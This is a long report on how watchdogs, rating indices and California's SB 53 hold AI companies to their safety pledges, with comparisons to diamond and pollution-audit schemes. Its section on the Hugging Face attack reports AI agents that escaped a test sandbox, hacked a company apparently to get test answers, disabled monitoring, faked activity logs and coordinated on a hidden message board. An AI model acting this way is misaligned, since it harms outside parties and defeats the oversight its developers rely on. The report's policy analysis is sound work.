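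In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stronger protections for the first time. That same month it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a flaw in its filters was more likely to cause this than a dishonest employee. The argument may be right, but outsiders have reason to be wary because Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it fell due.

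In a similar case, Anthropic decided on 10 February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It said that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed this threshold, version 2.2 of the policy would have required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation. However, Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it judged that the policy did not require one.

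The clearest case of a change that followed outside comment came in April 2026, when Anthropic revised two passages in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that, it said, readers had found unclear. The company rewrote its definition of the research threshold and stated explicitly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It said that neither edit significantly changed the substance. Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where it has no duty to do so, but a watchdog could hardly show this statement of intent to be false.

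FLI's July 2026 index recommended that Anthropic reverse its retreat on pausing. Version 3.4, released the same month, did not do so, but it probably came out too soon to be a response. It also reduced scrutiny inside the company. Anthropic had promised to show complete risk reports to all employees with regular security clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 people, with lightly edited versions for the rest. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

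### Promises that depend on competitors

FLI's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

Google had its conditional wording in February 2025, a year before Anthropic's rewrite, and OpenAI introduced its clause that April, so these companies were not simply copying version 3.0. Anthropic's own exception was older than both. The companies seem to have been responding to the same competition, although Anthropic's decision may make it easier for others to go further.

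Companies can keep conditional promises and still let their safeguards weaken. Suppose two companies each promise strong safeguards as long as the other has them. If one company's safeguards weaken, the other may relax its own, and then neither has a duty to improve. A watchdog that checks each company separately will find no breach, so it has to compare their conditions and ask whether any company would ever have to stop.

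AI companies have since revived the idea of a pause in an even more conditional form. According to FLI, Anthropic and OpenAI both said in June 2026 that they wanted the industry to be able to slow down or halt work on the most advanced models, and the head of Google DeepMind has also spoken in favour of a pause. All of them want other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. None has offered to go first, and the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

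### Which promises companies kept

Companies mostly kept their promises to produce safety frameworks and model cards, though sometimes late. A framework takes little more than the time to draft it, and a model card not much more. A pause could lose a leading developer its position in the market, and four of the companies that had promised one changed the promise before they had to act on it.

Anthropic's loss from rewriting its policy, r in the earlier model, appears to have been small. The company received critical headlines and lost some people's trust, but its overall score in FLI's index fell only from 2.67 to 2.66, and it stayed in first place with the best grade for safety frameworks. Other changes to the index may have hidden some of the new policy's effect, but the way FLI calculates the overall score also limits how much any single decision can lower it. Cutting Anthropic's grade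 for safety frameworks by a full letter would have lowered its overall score by only 0.17. An F instead of its B- would have lowered the score by about 0.45, enough to put Anthropic behind OpenAI.

Breaking the promise openly would have hurt Anthropic more than changing it. Williams and Freund think that releasing a model without adequate safeguards under the old policy would have drawn heavy public scrutiny and possibly regulatory action. If nobody had been watching, Anthropic could have left the promise in place and ignored it. Competition made Anthropic unwilling to stay bound by the promise, but the company may have changed the text openly because it was being watched.

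Anthropic says it could also have defined its future safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. Williams and Freund write that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one triggered expensive safeguards. Outsiders would have struggled to detect an undeclared crossing, because the company ran the tests.

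Mistral and Z.ai fit this explanation less well. A framework would have demanded little of them, yet they neither published one nor withdrew the promise. They may have expected to lose nothing by staying silent, and so saw no reason to make even a small effort. Anthropic is the opposite exception. It refused to let the Pentagon use its model for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and it kept those limits under pressure from its customer, at the considerable cost of losing the contract. Anthropic is not consistently cautious about military work, since FLI says that it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

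### Candour and specific promises

Scorecards give companies mixed incentives to be open. A company gets credit for answering FLI's survey, but reviewers may also criticise its answers. After OpenAI disclosed the timing of its external tests, FLI advised it to assess the risks of internal use before giving staff broad access. Companies that said nothing on the subject avoided that criticism. OpenAI still tied for the best grade in risk assessment, so its openness did not obviously hurt it.

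Specific promises have a similar problem. SaferAI gives companies credit in its ratings for setting a number, and FLI's reviewers complain when thresholds are vague. But once a company sets a number, anyone can catch it going over. Because xAI had set a limit on dishonesty, the Midas Project could make a clear accusation. If xAI had promised only to "consider honesty" before a release, it would have lost some marks for vagueness, but nobody could have shown a breach.

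A company that wants to avoid bad publicity might therefore choose a long, detailed framework with few firm numbers or deadlines. The published frameworks look much like this. FLI found that companies were updating them and adding detail but rarely set quantitative thresholds. That doesn't prove the companies were avoiding scrutiny. Anthropic argues that the science of testing is too immature for precise limits, and the fact that it struggled to decide whether models had crossed its own thresholds supports this.

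Trackers could reduce the problem by reporting weakened promises as a separate finding. FLI's grades don't show that Anthropic dropped its central commitment, though the accompanying text does. Giving a company a lower grade for withdrawing a promise than a rival gets for never making one would give companies a reason not to weaken their promises, but it might also discourage them from making ambitious ones.

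### Who acted on the grades

There is little public evidence that anyone with power over an AI company has acted on a grade.

Legislators have been the most active, but they have responded to frameworks and missing documents more than to scores. Anthropic says that voluntary policies such as its own helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives the reviewers for its AI Safety Index a guide to what these laws require, so the laws' influence on the index is more visible than the reverse. FLI also has access to politicians by other routes. According to a notice on its website, which does not mention grades, Florida's governor directed state agencies in March 2026 to work with FLI on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI.

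In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 on national security grounds, days after its public release. Anthropic had the highest grade in FLI's index at the time. Officials were concerned about what the model could do, and it is unclear whether a better score would have helped.

Customers have given no public sign that they choose between AI companies based on safety grades. The only customer known to have ended a contract over safety limits is the Pentagon, which wanted fewer limits.

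There is even less evidence that **investors and insurers** have acted on the grades. No investor appears to have sold a stake or set a condition because of a grade, and no insurer is known to have used one to set a premium. This may change, because grades for AI companies are recent and even ESG funds took up to two years to adjust their holdings after a rating changed. But those funds had already decided to use ratings, whereas FLI must first persuade investors to read its index.

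Staff put pressure on their employers, though there is no visible sign that watchdogs' scores prompt them to do so. FLI counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI who had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. None were in company leadership. Employees at Google DeepMind have also objected to military contracts.

Some companies have responded to a poor grade by disputing it. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul, since other companies that release model weights, such as Meta, have published theirs.

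Meta is the company most likely to have improved because of the index. It rose from sixth place to fourth, answered the survey and issued a fuller framework, in which it promises to publish a specification of how its models should behave. FLI scores companies on these specifications, and Meta has never published one. But the changes may have other causes. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such documents, legal deadlines were approaching, and FLI's reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to risk had shifted after a change of leadership. Meta has not publicly credited the index.

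Researchers could test the effect of pollution ratings because KLD rated some firms and not others. FLI grades nearly all the leading AI developers, so there are few comparable ungraded companies. Mistral received its first grade, an F, in July 2026, after missing the Seoul deadline by well over a year. If it published a framework now, it would be hard to tell whether it was responding to the grade or to the law, because it has also signed the European code of practice.

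## What changes when a watchdog can report a broken pledge to a prosecutor?

An AI company can ignore a poor grade with few consequences. It has had more reason to follow its own safety framework since January 2026, because California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general sue large developers that break theirs. In February and September 2026, the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaking that law, but the attorney general is not known to have brought a case under it. He sued OpenAI in November under older laws, over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents.

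### What SB 53 lets a watchdog see

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* makes a large developer liable for up to $1 million per violation if it does not publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, makes a misleading statement that the law prohibits or does not follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can bring the case, so if he decides not to, a watchdog can't go to court in his place.

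Companies still write their own rules under SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, on how little the law requires: a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary. In terms of the earlier model, SB 53 raises the penalty for breaking a promise but adds little to the penalty for rewriting one.

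The fine is also small. Even a company certain to be fined $1 million would not spend $10 million to keep a promise unless it also feared fines for several violations at once, or the loss of customers and contracts after a court ruled against it.

An analysis for the California Assembly shows that late changes to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes this weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

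SB 53 makes some safety information public and sends the rest to state officials, mainly at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The table draws on summaries by the law firms O'Melveny and ZwillGen, and on the bill digest published by the news organisation CalMatters.

| Information | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public |
| Report on each new or substantially changed model, with a summary of catastrophic risks | The public |
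| Assessments of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models | State officials |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | State officials |
| Employees' reports under the whistleblower rules | State officials |
| Anonymised totals of incidents, every year from 2027 | The public |

Californians can normally request government documents under the state's Public Records Act, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports. A watchdog can compare a company's published framework with its published report on a model, but still depends on staff, journalists or the company itself to find out what happened inside the company.

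Under SB 53, a company can't stop a covered employee from disclosing information if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is endangering the public or breaking this law. But late changes to the bill removed protection for contractors, and Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that amendments also narrowed who qualifies. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue only for an injunction and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), so an engineer who exposes a broken promise can't count on this law for compensation.

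### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made its first accusation within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cyber risk under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for classifying the dangers of new models. That rating meant OpenAI thought the model might help someone do significant damage, especially if they automated it or used it at scale.

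The framework calls for special safeguards against a high-risk model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that the model did not need them. In its safety report on the model, it had written that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify it.

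OpenAI's defence requires it to be right about both the text and the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him, though he is not a neutral reader because Encode co-sponsored SB 53. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in the model, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on tests it believed could serve as proxies. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

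A judge could interpret the framework by reading it. Outsiders would find it much harder to establish how autonomous the model was, because OpenAI chose the tests and ran them. The Midas Project's best point may be that if OpenAI knew its rule was unclear, it could have rewritten the rule before the release, instead of explaining its interpretation in a report that came out with the model.

The good-faith exemption may not help OpenAI much. It could protect the company's public claim to have complied, as long as its interpretation of the framework was reasonable. But the exemption covers only misleading statements, so leaving out the safeguards would still be a violation if a court decided that the framework required them.

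The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation. Prosecutors often take this position. As a result, The Midas Project could not tell whether officials had rejected its evidence, were still looking at it or had never read it.

### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with three more releases. Forlini lists them as a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. OpenAI's system cards, its reports on how it tested these models, had no section on any of the four categories in its Frontier Governance Framework and did not mention the risk tiers.

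OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. It told Fortune that this framework was still the "foundation" of its approach, and that the newer one "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory requirements".

This answer is incomplete. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess the risk that people lose control of a model, although the governance framework includes that risk as a category. A cyber rating can't replace an assessment of that risk, and OpenAI had disclosed in July that its own agents had escaped from a test.

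Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing by searching the system cards, so the September accusation takes less technical judgement to check than the February one. It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to publish the tiers, since its framework promises only "details" of its assessments. The Midas Project could only point out that OpenAI had not published any, while the attorney general could ask OpenAI whether it had assigned them privately.

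The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation, and several times that if it counted each missing tier separately.

OpenAI's two frameworks also make it less clear which promises are legally enforceable. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements", and it presents the governance framework as the document for specific regulatory obligations. If a court accepted this division, an accusation like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex might no longer fall under SB 53, because the promise would be in the voluntary document. A watchdog could still report the breach, but it would have to persuade a prosecutor to use another law.

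### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under other laws in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The case concerns an attack in July on Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that about 700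 agents took part.

In his complaint, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure environments with constant oversight, and that it did not follow its own internal policies. Watchdogs make the same kinds of allegations. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

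California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. Under it, Bonta can challenge an assurance as deceptive whether or not it appears in a safety framework. His public-nuisance claim is about the danger to everyone who relies on computers connected to the internet. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He is also asking for civil penalties.

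OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes the last point, saying OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Johnson (2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

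The case is at an early stage, and no court is known to have ruled on any of Bonta's claims by early December. A Reuters report of 23 November, published by The Jerusalem Post as *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*, added only that Bonta had defended the suit in his newsletter.

### Did SB 53 or a watchdog prompt the suit?

There is no public evidence that SB 53 or the Midas Project played a part in the case. The complaint's title page cites the unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. Its introduction mentions neither SB 53 nor the Midas Project, and Boone, Johnson and Lecher don't report that either played a part. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because breaking another law may count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

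The September accusation can't have started the investigation, which Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) had covered by 6 September, eight days before Forlini's article about the missing tiers. Bonta said at the time that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". The February accusation came earlier, but it concerned a different model and a missing safeguard, and nothing connects it to the suit.

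Much of the evidence in the complaint's introduction comes from OpenAI and people who have worked there. Bonta quotes a warning from current and former employees about losing control of AI. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone adds that the complaint uses OpenAI's reports that agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise.

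The attorneys general of fifteen other states had relied on similar evidence. In a letter to Altman on 3 August, they cited news reports, OpenAI's account and a technical report by Hugging Face, but no scorecard or tracker (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, told it to preserve its records and asked it to stop that kind of test.

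An attack on a well-known company gave these officials a reason to act without help from a watchdog. Watchdogs may be more useful for breaches that nobody else notices, such as a missing risk tier, but a busy prosecutor can also put those off more easily.

The suit shows what a prosecutor can add. A watchdog can count only the incidents that a company discloses or somebody leaks. Bonta's office could question OpenAI directly, and the public then learned of more than 80 losses of control. Even so, Bonta had to complain to a court that he had not received enough information.

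### The attack that SB 53 did not cover

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The law gives large developers 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", but defines the term narrowly. Most of the definition concerns actual harm, such as death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers a model that deceptively bypasses its developer's controls and makes a catastrophe significantly more likely, but only outside testing. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

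Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", the local news site Mission Local reported. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt in the attack, and the agents had escaped from a test, though one could argue that they were no longer in a test once they broke into a real company. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

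Part of this gap comes from late changes to the bill, which limited certain kinds of incident to those that cause harm. But a wider definition alone would not have informed the public, because OpenAI would have reported the attack only to state officials. The public learned of it from Hugging Face on 16 July and from OpenAI on 21 July. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed similar incidents. If another developer has had one and not disclosed it, a watchdog has no official record to find it in.

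OpenAI did let outsiders investigate, but it set the terms. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board where they left notes for one another, and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI restricted their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were or how effectively it had responded. Their report would therefore have been little help to a watchdog that wanted to know whether OpenAI had followed its own policies.

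An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He also wrote SB 53, the later compromise, and has reason to regret it, but he was running for Congress when he made the claim and had an interest in appearing right.

Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents,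 and set stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

OpenAI defined the incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It might not cover agents that hijacked a website without reaching confidential information, or agents that took over OpenAI's own systems, as Bonta says they have done. A watchdog would also want some of the incident reports to be made public.

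Calvin welcomed the proposal because many policymakers still do not realise that a model can be dangerous before its release. A Business Insider journalist offered a less charitable explanation, that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and take credit for restraint. Both may be true. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and there is no sign that lawmakers adopted it in time. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models in training if lawmakers refused.

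### New York, Illinois and independent audits

Two more states will soon have similar laws. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the trade publication The Paypers. Watchdogs will then be able to complain to authorities in a second state. The shorter deadline will help them only if officials publish the reports, or if companies announce incidents themselves because they have to report them anyway. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any developer the law covers.

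Illinois will go further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records could answer questions that the Midas Project could not, such as whether OpenAI had privately assigned risk tiers to GPT-6 Astra.

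How much watchdogs learn from the audits will depend on what the audits cover and how much of them is public. A watchdog would learn little from a one-line statement that a company complied, and the statement might make the watchdog's criticism easier to dismiss. A report that listed each commitment, the evidence that the company met it and any exceptions would be far more useful. Watchdogs could then spend less time checking whether a company had followed its framework and more time examining whether the framework was strict enough.

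OpenAI supports the New York and Illinois laws, and in June 2026 it proposed a federal framework based on them and SB 53, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A national law could extend independent audits to every state. But if it also replaced the state laws, it could leave watchdogs with a single federal enforcer and no other to turn to if that one ignored an accusation.

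## What makes watchdogs unreliable, or easy to silence?

A prosecutor or investor who acts on a watchdog's report has to trust the people who wrote it. Some watchdogs campaign for the policies they grade companies on, and several have worked alone with very little money. The companies and governments they criticise can also fight back. Zimbabwe jailed a man in 2010 after he passed information to the Kimberley Process (KP), and in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits.

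### A campaigner that gives grades

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades AI companies and also campaigns on AI policy. Two indicators in its AI Safety Index credit companies for answering FLI's own survey and for endorsing the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The second indicator partly measures agreement with a political demand, because a company could oppose the ban and still test its models carefully. FLI argues that endorsing the call publicly commits a company to restraint.

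Neither indicator can change a company's grade much. Both belong to the information-sharing domain, which has ten indicators and counts for a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, raising a company from an F to an A on one of them would add 4.0 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.07, to its overall score, and raising it on both would add about 0.13. The four highest-ranked companies all answered the survey, and none of their leaders signed the statement, so the two indicators explain little of how those four rank against each other.

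Small differences in score matter more near the bottom of the ranking. Z.ai's narrow lead over Alibaba could have come from either indicator, since Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the statement and nobody at Alibaba did. Another 0.07 points would also have raised xAI from an F to a D-. These are only estimates, because reviewers chose their own weights, and a reviewer who cared a great deal about superintelligence could have made the statement count for much more than a tenth of the domain.

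A third indicator covers companies' efforts to influence AI safety laws. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53 and for its connection to the political fund Leading the Future. Lobbying is relevant to safety because it affects the rules every developer has to follow, but OpenAI could reasonably object to being graded on it by an organisation that also lobbies.

OpenAI could also object to one of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur. She is the founder and president of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53 and supported a legal challenge to OpenAI's restructuring. FLI says it chose reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". Revanur's biography in the index discloses her position at Encode but doesn't mention the dispute.

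OpenAI finished 0.02 short of a C+, so one harsh grade in one domain could have kept it from the higher mark. There is no sign that Revanur marked OpenAI unfairly, but OpenAI can't check because it can't see her grades.

FLI has safeguards that make it hard for its staff to dictate a result. The staff use the same search methods for every company and leave the grading to outside reviewers. FLI also publishes the survey answers and gives reviewers a written standard for each letter grade, so that they don't simply rank companies against one another. But FLI still chooses the indicators and the reviewers, and it acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". It could show how much the choice of reviewers matters by publishing the range of scores each company would get if any one reviewer were left out.

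### Who pays, and for how many people

Donors are another possible source of bias. The Midas Project does not accept money from companies in the industries it monitors or from their leaders, and says it may refuse other gifts that could compromise its independence. Refusing industry money avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but rules out some of the richest potential donors in its field. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said it had brought in less than $75,000 in 2024 (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*), which is less than a thirteenth of SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation.

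Johnston was the Midas Project's only employee in October 2025, and Encode had three full-time staff. AI Lab Watch was also one person's project. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran it, had a second site, AISafetyClaims.org, which tracked what companies said about the safety of their models. He last updated both in September 2025, so AI Lab Watch does not cover Anthropic's decision five months later to drop its promise to pause.

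Other trackers can partly fill such a gap. FLI still used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' technical safety research for its 2026 index, but its staff added newer papers and companies that Stein-Perlman had not covered. They could do this because anyone can look up published research later. It is much harder to reconstruct a policy that a company quietly edited while nobody was keeping copies.

The NGOs in the diamond and security schemes have more members, but not necessarily more capacity. In November 2011 Global Witness listed 13 organisations in the KP's Civil Society Coalition. Ten were based in Africa or Brazil, close to the mines, including two in the Democratic Republic of Congo and one in Sierra Leone. But the coalition later lost Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada, both of which had employed full-time staff for KP work.

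The private security association has about one member NGO for every three member companies, and it pays the NGO directors only their expenses. The European Union funds NGO training, which avoids dependence on the security industry, but governments also belong to the association and hire security companies.

If only one person is checking whether a company keeps a promise, a breach will almost certainly go undetected once that person changes jobs. A company that expects this loses nothing by waiting for the scrutiny to end.

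### Does access soften criticism?

A watchdog that wants survey answers or a seat at a meeting has a reason not to offend whoever can provide them. Nobody seems to have measured how often NGOs tone down their findings for this reason, and the evidence from individual cases is mixed.

The diamond NGOs let governments adopt a lenient work plan for Zimbabwe in November 2009, while Human Rights Watch, which had no seat in the KP, was calling for a boycott of Marange diamonds. Access may have softened the NGOs' position, but they may also have judged correctly that they couldn't get anything better, and 19 months later they walked out. FLI used OpenAI's survey answers to criticise the company, so the prospect of another survey evidently didn't keep FLI quiet.

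The KP's own monitor, Abbey Chikane, is a more worrying example. Human Rights Watch notes that the Zimbabwean government organised both of his fact-finding missions in 2010. In his first report, he played down the abuses and said little about how the government had awarded the mining contracts. He may have seen his job as a technical one, but he also relied on the government under investigation to show him around.

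Money creates a similar problem for the specialists who test AI models before release. FLI's reviewers noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay outside testers, and thought this limited the testers' independence. Nobody has shown that payment changed what these testers reported, but there is very good evidence that it can change what auditors report.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

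*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed an annual environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

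The rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their licence for inaccurate reports, and a factory that failed to submit an audit could be shut down. Yet auditors and factories both said that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). This was less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them all. The regulator distrusted the reports so much that it barely reviewed them.

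Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory couldn't choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
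- They sent independent engineers, without warning, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a factory was within the legal limit. Many gave figures just below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly in the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the change in incentives and not from hiring more honest people.

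In response, the factories also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically vary). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The researchers introduced all four changes together, so they couldn't say how much each one contributed, although they found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. The result also comes from a place where a regulator could close a factory, so honest reports about a voluntary pledge might have much less effect.

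The experiment shows that professional standards and the threat of losing a licence may not stop auditors from softening their reports when the company they audit can hire someone else next year. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could run into the same problem if AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. The auditors in the experiment were paid contractors, not NGOs, so it doesn't show that watchdogs soften their criticism to keep their access. But a company that answers surveys or admits researchers has a weaker version of the same power, since it can refuse next time.

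The random rechecks would be the easiest part of the experiment for watchdogs to copy. One tracker could rescore a sample of another's indicators and publish the differences. This would catch carelessness and bias, but not a company's false claims if both trackers had believed them.

### The arrest of Farai Maguwu

Farai Maguwu directed the Centre for Research and Development, a Zimbabwean member of the Civil Society Coalition that documented abuses by security forces at Marange. On 25 May 2010 he met Chikane and gave him an internal government document. Two days later, intelligence agents raided Maguwu's home, seized papers and equipment, and arrested his nephew, according to Mines and Communities. Maguwu and his colleagues went into hiding, and police threatened lawyers who tried to see the nephew. Global Witness reported that Maguwu gave himself up after police severely beat a member of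 his family.

The state charged Maguwu with publishing false information prejudicial to the state. According to IDEX Online, Chikane's report called the document "Top Secret" and said somebody had obtained it fraudulently from police files. If it came from police files, it was presumably genuine, which is hard to reconcile with a charge of publishing false information. Amnesty International (2010) considered Maguwu a prisoner of conscience.

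The other NGOs in the coalition held the KP partly responsible for Maguwu's arrest. Partnership Africa Canada's director, Bernard Taylor, said the arrest was directly related to the information Maguwu had given the KP. The coalition demanded that the KP suspend Chikane and the monitoring arrangement for Marange. The KP instead authorised two shipments of Marange diamonds that July.

Maguwu was in custody from 3 June and got bail a few days before the July meeting. VOA Zimbabwe reports that he spent 31 days in jail, while Amnesty International's *Zimbabwe court drops charges against diamond fields activist* (2010) reports five weeks. The longer figure is more likely, because Amnesty was still calling for his release on 6 July, 33 days after his arrest. In October the prosecution dropped the case and a magistrate dismissed the charges, though the state could bring them again.

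The arrest also caused trouble for Zimbabwe by setting off protests in the diamond industry that threatened the talks on exports, according to Diamond World's *WDC applauds dismissal of charges against Farai Maguwu*. The World Diamond Council had demanded that the charges be dropped, and later said the case had cast a shadow over the negotiations. The industry wanted Marange diamonds on the market legally, and the arrest made this harder to defend.

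The raid disrupted the centre's work, because its staff were in hiding and the state had its documents and equipment. But it didn't silence Maguwu. In November 2011, while in New York to receive an award from Human Rights Watch, he publicly criticised the deal that had just released Marange diamonds for export.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

On 19 August 2025 a man knocked on Johnston's door in Oklahoma with legal papers from OpenAI. Elon Musk was suing to stop OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, and OpenAI wanted evidence from its critics. Johnston and the Midas Project each received a 15-page subpoena, a formal demand for documents in a court case. Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, also received subpoenas, and a sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's during dinner. Other recipients included FLI and the San Francisco Foundation.

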